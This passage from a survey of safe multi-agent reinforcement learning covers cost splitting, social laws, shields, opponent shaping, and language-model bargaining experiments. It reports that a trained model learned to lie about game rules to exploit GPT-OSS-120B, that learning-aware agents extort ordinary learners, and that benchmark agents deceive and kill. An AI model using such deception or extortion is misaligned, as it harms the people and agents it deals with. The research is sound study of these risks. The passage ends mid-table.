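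Another difficulty is deciding which agent should change its behavior. Gu and colleagues assign costs to individual agents, but C's loss may result from what A and B do together. Zheng and colleagues study this problem with three robots carrying a large object past an obstacle. To avoid a collision, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep moving toward the goal. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and they get stuck.

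SafeDiSTL divides the cost according to how much a small change in each agent's action would have affected the violation. Suppose the team's cost rises by 2, and the three robots' sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1. The first robot then receives a cost of 4 and the others receive 1 each, so the average is still 2. SafeDiSTL completed the transport task safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other constrained methods. It also achieved 50% to 68% more throughput in a traffic task.

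To calculate these sensitivities, the designer needs a simulator that can show how small changes in actions affect everything that follows. Even then, the sensitivities may not identify who is responsible. If A and B both take the shortcut and either alone would have ruined C's work, a small change by either may make no difference. Both sensitivities are then zero, and SafeDiSTL divides the cost equally.

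SafeDiSTL's cost also counts only the worst violation so far in an episode. This makes sense for an object that must keep clear of a wall, but it would be a poor measure of repeated losses, because a team that had already taken one of C's soups could take another without raising its cost.

If there are several outsiders, a single limit on their total loss would let the team impose all of it on one of them. Giving each outsider a separate limit prevents this, but the limits may conflict. *Resolving conflicting constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning with layered safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes such conflicts among robots trying to avoid collisions. Traditional control methods can guarantee safety when only a few robots interact, but conflicts between the robots' constraints make this difficult in larger groups. Choi and colleagues combine several layers of safety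 measures to address the problem.

### Laws that leave everyone's goals within reach

A stricter option is to forbid the harmful action. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed that designers agree on rules before their agents start work. Their example is a building with about 100 mobile robots programmed by different people. No single person can plan for every encounter, and the robots would waste time negotiating at every step. A rule that all robots keep to the right prevents head-on collisions without such planning or negotiation.

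Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic laws for robots on a square grid. The first law makes every robot follow the same winding route through all the squares. The robots never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot might have to travel through nearly all 10,000 to reach a neighboring square.

A second law is less restrictive. It sets up a network of one-way roads, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and has special rules for the areas between the roads. It requires that robots can detect others one square away and that there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. On a large grid with n squares per side, this law adds about 2n steps to a trip, so a trip that would take n steps on an empty grid takes about 3n.

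Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. They want each agent to be free to achieve its own goals but to have "not enough freedom to foil those of others". A ban on the shortcut is useful in this sense, because A and B can still take the long way and C can finish its work. A ban on all movement by A and B would also protect C, but it would not be useful because A and B could not reach their own goals.

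This standard covers only whether agents can reach their goals, not delays or lost points, so a useful law could still make C's work take much longer. It also protects only the goals that the designer includes. If the designer considers only A's and B's goals, a law that leaves C unable to finish can still count as useful.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz identify conditions that make it easier, and a designer only has to solve the problem once if the agents and environment stay the same. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz add in *Minimal Social Laws* (1998) that a useful law should restrict agents as little as possible. For example, if C works only in the mornings, the law could allow the shortcut in the afternoon.

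All of this assumes that agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) points out in *stable social laws* that if different people design the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow. A ban on the shortcut is such a law for A and B, who lose 2 points by obeying it.

### Shields that block actions during learning

A shield is a program that enforces a rule by checking a learner's possible actions at every step and blocking the unsafe ones, so it does not rely on the agents to obey the rule. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) explain in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that any policy operating under a shield is safe, both during learning and afterward. MAPPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, can raise its penalty only after the agents have exceeded the limit.

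The shield needs a model of the environment to determine which actions to block. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes a shield for a learner that shares its environment with other agents. While the learner is on its way to its next decision, the shield calculates the lowest possible probability of a safety violation after each available action, accounting for the other agents' movements in the meantime.

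ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to several learners. With ten agents and five actions each, a single shield for the whole group may have to consider almost 10 million combinations of actions at every step. Brorholt and colleagues therefore use separate shields, each of which can rely on guarantees about what the other agents will do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work.

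A shield could protect C by blocking the entrance to the shortcut, however much A and B would gain from taking it. But if A and B are not penalized for trying to enter, they may go back to the shortcut once the shield is gone, as they would if a toll were removed. The shield also protects C only from harms that its model predicts. If A and B find a second shortcut that ruins C's work in a way the designer did not foresee, the shield will not block it.

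## Trust-and-Split: teaching language models to reciprocate

Trust-and-Split is a bargaining game in which two language models repeatedly divide a pile of coins. Each model's reward is its own points, and no limit, shield or contract stops it from taking too much, so it can learn restraint only from how the other player responds. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) designed the game in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* and used it to test a training method that teaches models to reciprocate, which means cooperating with partners who cooperate and stopping when they don't.

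### The three games

Piche and colleagues trained models on three games of 10 rounds each. The simplest is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The researchers labeled the two actions A and B in the prompt and left out the game's name, because the models' training data probably includes discussions of it.

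In Split No-Comm, the players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players can see all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. Both players propose at the same time how many of each item to keep. For each kind of item, a player receives

q · p / max(q, p + p′)

Here q is the number of items available, p is the player's own proposal and p′ is the other player's. If there are enough items, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they share the items in proportion to their proposals.

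Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, but it hides the values and lets the players talk. A round has five steps:

1. Each player receives a different private hand: rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors. The coins are worth more to Alice, but neither player knows this yet.
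2. Alice sends a message saying that she has rock. Bob replies that he has scissors. Either of them could have lied.
3. Both propose at the same time how many of the 10 coins to keep.
4. The split rule divides the coins, and each player earns points for its share.
5. Both players see the hands and proposals, which exposes any lie before the next round.

| Alice proposes | Bob proposes | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total |
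|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last row could occur if Bob lied and Alice believed him. In the second row, Bob gains 5 points by claiming everything, and Alice loses 50. If Bob's reward included Alice's points with a weight above one tenth, he would do better to leave her the coins.

Each player can expect the winning hand half the time. Two players who always give the coins to whoever values them more will therefore earn an average of 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for two who always claim everything.

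### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

Researchers have known since the 1990s that simple learning programs tend to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Language models might have behaved differently, because they had already learned social norms from human text and their developers' training. Piche and colleagues tested this by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in self-play, rewarding each player for its own points.

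Every model became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight from poor play to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models honestly told each other their hands but still claimed all the coins.

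Rewarding both players for the sum of their points solved this problem, but the resulting agents kept cooperating even with greedy partners. They averaged 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum, but 17.5 with greedy agents, who earned 50.6. A player who claims every coin when holding the winning hand averages at least 25 against a greedy partner, so these cooperators must sometimes have given up coins that were worth 10 points to them.

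### Shaping what the other player learns

An ordinary learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. An agent that uses opponent shaping takes into account that the other player is learning too, and that its own behavior affects what the other player learns. ("Opponent" here means any other player, including a potential partner.)

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Agent 1 maximizes

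V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

V₁ is agent 1's expected return, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies. Δθ₂ is the learning step that agent 2 would take to increase its own return. This adds a term to agent 1's usual update, proportional to

(∇₂V₁)ᵀ · ∇₁∇₂V₂

The gradient ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in agent 2's policy would affect agent 1's return. The matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would affect the direction in which agent 2 learns. Yang and colleagues' incentive method, described earlier, follows similar reasoning, but there agent 1 influences agent 2 by giving it rewards, while a LOLA agent uses its ordinary moves. For example, if the LOLA agent answers defection with defection, agent 2 learns that cooperating brings a higher return.

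Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player earns −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA agent and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent was paired with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner earned less than its partner but more than it would have earned with another ordinary learner, so whether LOLA harmed it depends on which comparison is used.

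LOLA has practical drawbacks. It requires access to the other agent's parameters. With this access, LOLA agents in the Coin Game, a version of Coins, took coins of their own color about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters from behavior, while agents that ignore color would be expected to reach 50%. LOLA also assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. Piche and colleagues note that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for a language model with billions of parameters.

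*LOQA* (2024) removed the need to simulate the other agent's learning step. It assumes that the other agent is more likely to choose actions from which it expects a higher return. Agent 1 can then influence those choices by changing how much return the other agent gets from each action.

### The Advantage Alignment formula

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, started from the same assumption and reduced opponent shaping to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method is based on advantages. The advantage of a move is how much better an agent's return is after that move than it would have expected beforehand. Ordinary training makes moves with positive advantages more likely and moves with negative advantages less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round t with

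A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t), where S(t) = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k

Each part has a simple meaning:

- A₁(t) is the usual advantage, so agent 1 still cares about its own return.
- S(t) describes how well the game has recently gone for agent 1. The discount factor γ gives less weight to older rounds.
- A₂(t) shows whether the current round's moves are good or bad for agent 2.
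- β sets the strength of the extra term. At zero, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

The signs of S(t) and A₂(t) determine whether the extra term encourages a move.

| How the game has gone for agent 1 | Move is good for agent 2 | Move is bad for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Well, S(t) > 0 | Encouraged | Discouraged |
| Badly, S(t) < 0 | Discouraged | Encouraged |

The following example shows Alice's training signal over three rounds, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The advantages are made up.

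| Round | What happens | Alice's advantage | Bob's advantage | S(t) | Extra term | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Alice cooperates, Bob is greedy | −4 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | Alice claims all the coins | 1 | −2 | −1.98 | 3.56 | 4.56 |

In round 1, there is no history, so the extra term is zero. In round 2, S(t) is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the extra term is 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 4.86. Ordinary training would have discouraged Alice's generosity because it lowered her score by 4 points. The extra term makes the total slightly positive because Bob had treated her well until then.

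By round 3, Bob's greed has made S(t) negative (0.81 × 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.98). Alice's retaliation hurts Bob, so the extra term is 0.9 × (−1.98) × (−2) = 3.56, and training strongly encourages the retaliation. Alice is learning tit-for-tat, cooperating after good treatment and retaliating after bad.

The factor βγS(t) works like the weight w on another agent's return in the mixed rewards described earlier, except that it changes during the game, from 1.62 in round 2 to −1.78 in round 3. When the weight is negative, the learner gains from making another agent worse off, so Advantage Alignment deliberately trains agents to do harm in some circumstances. The threat of that harm protects them from exploitation.

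Duque and colleagues also showed that the strength of the extra term, β, affects how agents protect apples in Melting Pot's seven-player version of Harvest. With β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. With β = 1, agents guarded their own bushes and shot anyone who approached. With β = 2, they moved between bushes and left some apples on each. This earned the most for the group, but greedy agents could exploit it. The agents that guarded bushes scored highest with unfamiliar partners, averaging 1.63 on the normalized scale, compared with 0.94 for the best of the other methods. As in Perolat and colleagues' experiments, agents preserved the apples partly by keeping others away from them.

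With more than two players, the formula adds up everyone else's advantages and multiplies the total by the same S(t). *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses this version. It can harm bystanders, because S(t) records that agent 1 did badly but not who was responsible. If Bob takes Alice's coins, the extra term encourages moves that hurt Carol just as strongly as moves that hurt Bob. Alice may still learn to tell them apart if only Bob changes his behavior in response.

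### Adapting the method to language models

The formula needs an estimate of each player's advantage in every round. Researchers usually train a second network to predict returns, but this has often worked badly for language models. Another common approach is to generate many continuations from the same point and compare them, but this takes too much compute in a long conversation.

Piche and colleagues instead play K complete games with the same random seed, so that the players receive the same hands in every game. A player's advantage is its return from a given round onward, minus its average return from that round onward in the other K − 1 games. For example, if Alice's returns in four such games are 300, 260, 240 and 220, her advantage in the first is 300 − 240 = 60. Because the hands were the same, the difference comes from how the players acted, not from luck in the deal.

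The second addition is a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. In half of the games, the agent plays with one of these instead of its current copy. This resembles fictitious co-play in Overcooked. Storing many versions of a language model would normally take a lot of memory, but Piche and colleagues train and store only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, for each version.

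Training requires access to both players' reward functions to measure how well each player is doing. After training, each agent sees only what a player would normally see. A company could therefore train an agent with this method in a simulator and then use it with agents from other companies, although this relies on those agents behaving enough like its training partners.

### Results with different partners

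Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B eight times on each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with themselves and with unconditional cooperators. They lost the first round to a permanent defector and then defected too.

The table gives average points per round in the other two games. Where a cell has two numbers, they are in the same order as the names. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents follow fixed rules, which imply that two cooperators earn 127.5 each. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were trained on the summed reward and the greedy agents on individual rewards.

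| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

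The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners and earned much more with copies of themselves than greedy agents did with each other. Their average scores still fell short of full cooperation, partly because the averages include failed training runs.

A harder test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit a fixed one. Piche and colleagues first trained a Qwen model with ordinary reinforcement learning against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, then asked GPT-OSS-120B to propose less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, ended the same way. These were 2025 models with little time to reason, so the experiment is better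 evidence of what reward can teach an agent to do than of how easily current models can be fooled.

When the fixed opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. Cooperation was the best response to a partner that retaliated and then forgave. This is the strongest evidence that reciprocity can protect an agent's own goals, because the new learner had no other incentive to cooperate. But it trained with ordinary gradient methods, and a more thorough search might still find a weakness.

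Piche and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn and ran each version three times. The table shows average points per round when agents played with copies of themselves.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past selves | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
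| No extra term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the extra term, agents became greedy in all three games, even though they still played with past versions of themselves. The buffer mattered most in Split No-Comm, and the group baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and messages make returns vary more.

If the extra term is too strong, agents can gain by doing badly when their partner also does badly, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play. That value ranged from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split, so a designer would have to choose it again for each new game.

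### When the partner never retaliates

The last row of the results table shows a weakness in reciprocity as a way to prevent harm. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator earns 49.9 with another cooperator but 37.1 with an Advantage Alignment agent, so the agent does 12.8 points of harm per round compared with a cooperative partner. The harm is about the same compared with a partner that claims nothing (the inaction baseline), because the cooperator would still leave the coins it valued less.

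In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agent harms itself as well as the cooperator, scoring 44.9 when it could have scored 49.9 by fully cooperating. In Split No-Comm, the agent benefits from the harm. It scores 6.5 points more than it would with full cooperation, while the cooperator scores 24.8 points less. Full cooperation would have given the agent a higher reward in that game if its reward had also counted the cooperator's points with a weight above about 0.26.

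Some of this exploitation comes from failed training. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the averages include them. If those two agents treated cooperators as ordinary greedy agents do, the other six earned about 43 in Trust-and-Split and their cooperative partners earned about 44, so on average the six did not exploit their partners. The same calculation for Split No-Comm gives about 131 for the six agents and 114 for their partners, so even the successful runs seem to have produced some exploitation in that game.

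The formula suggests why. If a partner cooperates in every game, the partner's behavior doesn't make any game go better than the others. S(t) then averages close to zero, so the extra term does little to reward generosity in return, while the agent's own advantage still favors taking more. Retaliation would deter the agent, but an unconditional cooperator never retaliates. Melting Pot's Coins scenarios reward the same pattern.

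Outsiders are even worse off, because the formula includes the partner's advantage but leaves out everyone else's. Suppose the coins in Trust-and-Split belonged to C, who lost 20 points for every coin the players took. Alice and Bob would still learn to tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever valued them more. Together they would earn 100 points each round, while C would lose 200. C could not teach them anything by retaliating, because C has no move in the game.

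### How reliable is the training?

Two of the eight runs failed, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to release the resulting agent. Piche and colleagues traced the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate its messages and those the training software calculated for them. The updates became less accurate, and the models increasingly ignored the required answer format.

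The method also failed when Piche and colleagues trained a model from a second family, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the model produced malformed output. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the method might still work on it with different ones. All the successful results come from Qwen2.5, whereas ordinary training produced greed in several model families.

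All three games have only two players, which makes reciprocity easier. If Bob is the only other player, Alice knows whom to punish, and the punishment harms nobody else. In a group of seven, she may not know who took the last apple, and a free rider may go unpunished because anyone who punished it would lose more than they gained.

### Watching the other player learn

Advantage Alignment assumes that the other player responds to incentives but never observes that player learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) gave agents a memory that spans many episodes, long enough to see how a partner changes. Each agent maximizes its total reward across all the episodes, as if they were one long game. The method needs neither the partner's parameters nor the second derivatives that LOLA uses.

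Deciding how much credit to give each move is difficult. An ordinary learner updates its policy from a batch of B games played in parallel. A move directly affects the rest of its own game. It also slightly affects all B games in the next episode, through the partner's update. The method therefore credits each move with 1/B of the remaining reward in its own game, plus the average reward across the batch in all later episodes. M-FOS, an earlier method, gives too much weight to the current episode, and groups that Meulemans and colleagues trained with it fell into mutual defection.

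In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, what these agents learned depended on their training partners:

| Training partners | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learners only | The agent extorts them |
| Other learning-aware agents only | Mutual defection |
| A mixture of both | Learning-aware agents cooperate with each other and extort ordinary learners |

Extortion means making cooperation the other player's best option while keeping an unfair share of the gains. Meulemans and colleagues explain that ordinary learners give a learning-aware agent a reason to stop defecting, because it can see that its moves change what they do. Playing with other learning-aware agents removes the reason to extort, because they are harder to exploit. The agent needs both kinds of experience to become cooperative, but the ordinary learners get exploited.

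This also helps explain how LOLA agents behave. When a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the partner it simulates stays close to its real partner, another LOLA agent that resists extortion. When it looks 20 steps ahead, it mostly plans for an ordinary learner, so two such agents try to extort each other and both do badly.

Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment in a two-player version of Cleanup. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other than agents trained by other methods did. When paired with ordinary learners, they got the learners to do most of the cleaning. The ordinary learners still earned more on average than they did with agents trained by other methods, because both players spent less time shooting and the river stayed cleaner. But the learning-aware agents took an unfair share of the improvement, like the proposer of a contract.

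Shaping between language models can also benefit one player or both. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes ShapeLLM, a method that trains one language model to influence another's learning through repeated play. In some games, the shaper steered its opponent toward outcomes that maximized the shaper's own payoff, while in others, such as Stag Hunt, it guided both players to cooperate. The ability to shape a partner is therefore not a safeguard by itself, because its effect on the partner depends on the game and the shaper's reward.

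### Lessons that taught pessimism

Writing advice into the prompt would take much less compute than training. Piche and colleagues tried this by telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two bargaining games.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tried to teach cooperation through a sequence of games. Four language models played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a short public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' next prompt. The models' weights never changed. The final test was a 10-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other.

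| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All the games in random order | 182.0 |
| All the games in the planned order | 153.6 |
| The planned order with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum lowered payoffs by 27.4%. In the early games, which lasted only three rounds, the models learned to expect betrayal, and they still expected it in a longer game where cooperation could have raised their payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full curriculum. When the models were given neutral lessons instead, such as advice to consider the options carefully, it appeared in less than 5%, and payoffs were higher than with no preparation. The drop in payoffs therefore came from the lessons in the full curriculum rather than from the experience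 of playing the games.

Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that they did not try starting with games where cooperation succeeds, or using lessons written by people. Their result is a warning about this curriculum, not evidence against teaching through games in general. It also doesn't show what would happen if the models had learned by updating their weights. But the same risk plausibly applies to training, because agents trained mostly on short games with greedy partners have good reason to expect greed.

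They also tested whether simple messages helped. In a four-player Stag Hunt, letting each model send one word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in groups of different models. In the public goods game with its usual payoffs, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Players who signaled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the researchers raised the group's return from 1.6 times to four times what it put in, messages led every player to contribute fully and payoffs rose.

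## Moral rewards: training a language model against betrayal

An agent that has learned to reciprocate may still take from partners who never retaliate. A moral reward doesn't depend on retaliation. The designer writes a moral principle as a formula and uses the result as the model's training reward, either instead of the points it earns for itself or in addition to them.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried this with Gemma2-2b-it, an open-weight language model with about 2 billion parameters. It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the model's own first:

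| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

### A rule and a sum

The first moral reward comes from deontological ethics, which judges an action by whether it follows a rule. The rule here forbids defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.

R = −ξ if the model defects and its partner cooperated last round, and R = 0 otherwise

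Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 3. The second reward comes from utilitarian ethics, which judges an action by its effect on total welfare. It is a shared reward, the sum of both players' points:

R = r₁ + r₂

The table gives both rewards for the four possible outcomes of a round. The rule-based reward has two columns because it depends on what the partner did in the previous round.

| Model | Partner | Model's points | Welfare reward | Rule, partner cooperated last round | Rule, partner defected last round |
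|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

The welfare reward is 2 points higher for cooperating than for defecting, whatever the partner does. The rule against betrayal favors cooperation only after the partner has cooperated. After the partner defects, both moves earn 0, so the rule neither rewards nor penalizes retaliation.

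Tennant and colleagues also tested a combined reward, the model's own points minus the penalty for breaking the rule. If the partner cooperated last round, defecting gains 1 point but incurs a penalty of 3, so cooperating is better by 2. If the partner defected, there is no penalty and defecting is better by 1. The combined reward therefore favors tit-for-tat when each round is considered separately, and any penalty ξ above 1 would have the same effect.

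The rule is easier to apply outside a simulation than the welfare reward. As Tennant and colleagues point out, it requires only a memory of the partner's last move, while the welfare reward requires knowing what both players earned. But the rule's penalty doesn't depend on how much the partner loses, so it would still be 3 if a betrayal made the partner lose 300 points.

Neither reward protects an outsider. The welfare reward leaves out C's points, and the rule covers only partners who have cooperated. C makes no moves, so it cannot cooperate.

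### What the model learned

The prompt included the payoff table, both players' previous moves, and a question about which action would achieve the highest score. As in Piche and colleagues' experiments, the prompt did not name the game, and the moves were labeled action1 and action2. Any answer other than those two labels earned −6.

The model trained for 1,000 episodes, either with a program that played tit-for-tat (5 rounds per episode) or with a second language model that was learning at the same time (3 rounds per episode). Tennant and colleagues ran each experiment five times. The results below are for the tit-for-tat partner.

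| Reward | Learned behavior |
|---|---|
| Own points | Defects |
| Rule | Almost never defects against a cooperator, and generally prefers to cooperate |
| Welfare | Cooperates, and so does the partner |
| Own points and rule | Cooperates and defects about equally often, but avoids defecting against a cooperator |

With a second learner as the partner, the results were similar, though the models trained on the welfare and combined rewards defected slightly more.

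The model's defection under the selfish reward is odd because, as shown earlier, a learner with a tit-for-tat partner does better by cooperating unless it discounts the future heavily. The defection suggests that training credited each move mainly with the points from the same round. Giving more weight to points from later rounds might have produced cooperation with this partner without any moral reward.

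Tennant and colleagues also tried writing each principle into the prompt of an untrained model. The model rarely gave a valid answer with or without the principle, so the experiment can't show whether training works better than instruction.

### Undoing a selfish habit

In another experiment, the model trained on its own points for 500 episodes and then on one of the two moral rewards for another 500. It began to cooperate more after the switch, but by the end it cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward throughout. Tennant and colleagues attribute the gap to the shorter moral training.

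It is unclear how much of the selfishness remained. Tennant and colleagues say the retrained models played similarly to the purely moral ones in later tests, but they also report that the purely moral models broke the moral principles less than all the others did. When a prompt mentioned a game and the other player's last move but gave no payoffs, the model retrained on the rule tended to copy defection, while the model trained only on the rule tended to copy cooperation.

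### Four unfamiliar games

A model that has learned concern for its partner should choose a different action when the old one starts to do harm, while a model that has learned a habit would repeat the old action. Tennant and colleagues tested how far the training carried over to four other games with the same format but different payoffs. The moves had new names, action3 and action4, and the partner moved at random.

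The model trained on the rule almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated, and it mostly defected against one who had just defected. It was responding to the partner's last move rather than giving one fixed answer. But the rule doesn't depend on payoffs, so a model could follow it in all five games without reading the payoff table.

The welfare reward allows a stricter test, because the best action depends on the payoffs. The model trained with this reward almost always chose the first action, which corresponds to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the two players' average combined payoff per round if a model always chooses the same action and its partner chooses at random.

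| Game | Always the first action | Always the second action | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 | 8 |

In four of the five games, always choosing the first action is at least as good for the pair as always choosing the second, so a model that chose it out of habit would look as if it were promoting welfare. Only Defective Coordination can distinguish habit from promoting welfare. In that game, each player earns 4 if both choose the second action, 1 if both choose the first and nothing if they differ. The model kept choosing the first action, which left both it and its partner with less than they could have earned.

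The habit also explains the pattern of results across the games. Always choosing the first action falls 10% short of the highest possible total in Chicken, 17% in the prisoner's dilemma, 31% in Stag Hunt, 50% in Bach or Stravinsky and 88% in Defective Coordination. Tennant and colleagues similarly report that the model did better in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, worse in the other three games, and especially badly in Defective Coordination. They suggest the model had learned a bias toward cooperation because cooperation was always best in its training game.

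### Swapping the labels

Further tests in the paper's appendix support this explanation. In one, Tennant and colleagues went back to the original names but swapped their meanings, so that action2 now meant cooperating. The selfish model kept choosing action2, which made it look very moral, and the models with moral training looked worse than before.

In another test, the researchers kept the new names and rearranged the payoff table. Swapping only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When they swapped both, the selfish model again appeared more cooperative than the moral ones. The selfish model had learned to choose actions partly by their position in the table.

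The models behaved much the same when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. Tennant and colleagues also tested a scenario without numbers, in which two people share a flat and each can clean it or wait for the other to do so. The choices became more random, but models with moral training still leaned toward cleaning and the selfish model toward waiting. This is the best evidence in the paper that the models learned something broader than a habit, although cleaning was also the first of the two options.

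Selfishness also carried over. When a prompt mentioned a game but gave no payoffs, the selfish model was more likely than chance to choose the action that would count as defecting against a cooperator. Training a model on a competitive game therefore risks affecting its behavior elsewhere.

### Text adventures with harm labels

A prisoner's dilemma has only one way to harm somebody, while MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, has many. It consists of 134 text-based games in which the player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, and the actions have both game points and labels for harmful behavior.

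Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe three kinds of measurement:

- **Ethical violations.** These are actions that break a moral rule, such as deceiving, stealing or killing. The benchmark defines 13 types, and the score is the number of scenes in which the agent commits one.
- **Disutility.** This is the number of scenes in which the agent's action reduces other characters' well-being.
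- **Power.** This score adds up the agent's physical power, money, social influence and influence over others' well-being.

The first two scores count harmful scenes without measuring the size of the harm, so ruining a character's life in one scene counts for less than insulting people in two. All three scores are scaled so that an agent choosing at random gets 100. That agent lies and kills, so an agent that scores 100 is far from harmless.

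Mujtaba and colleagues retrained the benchmark's reinforcement learning agents on 10 of its 30 test games. One agent learned from game points alone. The other had what the benchmark calls an artificial conscience, a language model that predicts whether an action is immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. If a prediction exceeds a threshold, training lowers the action's estimated value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

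Here λ is the weight of the penalty. The table also includes a language model that received no training on the games, with and without an instruction to behave ethically.

| Agent | Points, % of those available | Violations | Disutility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
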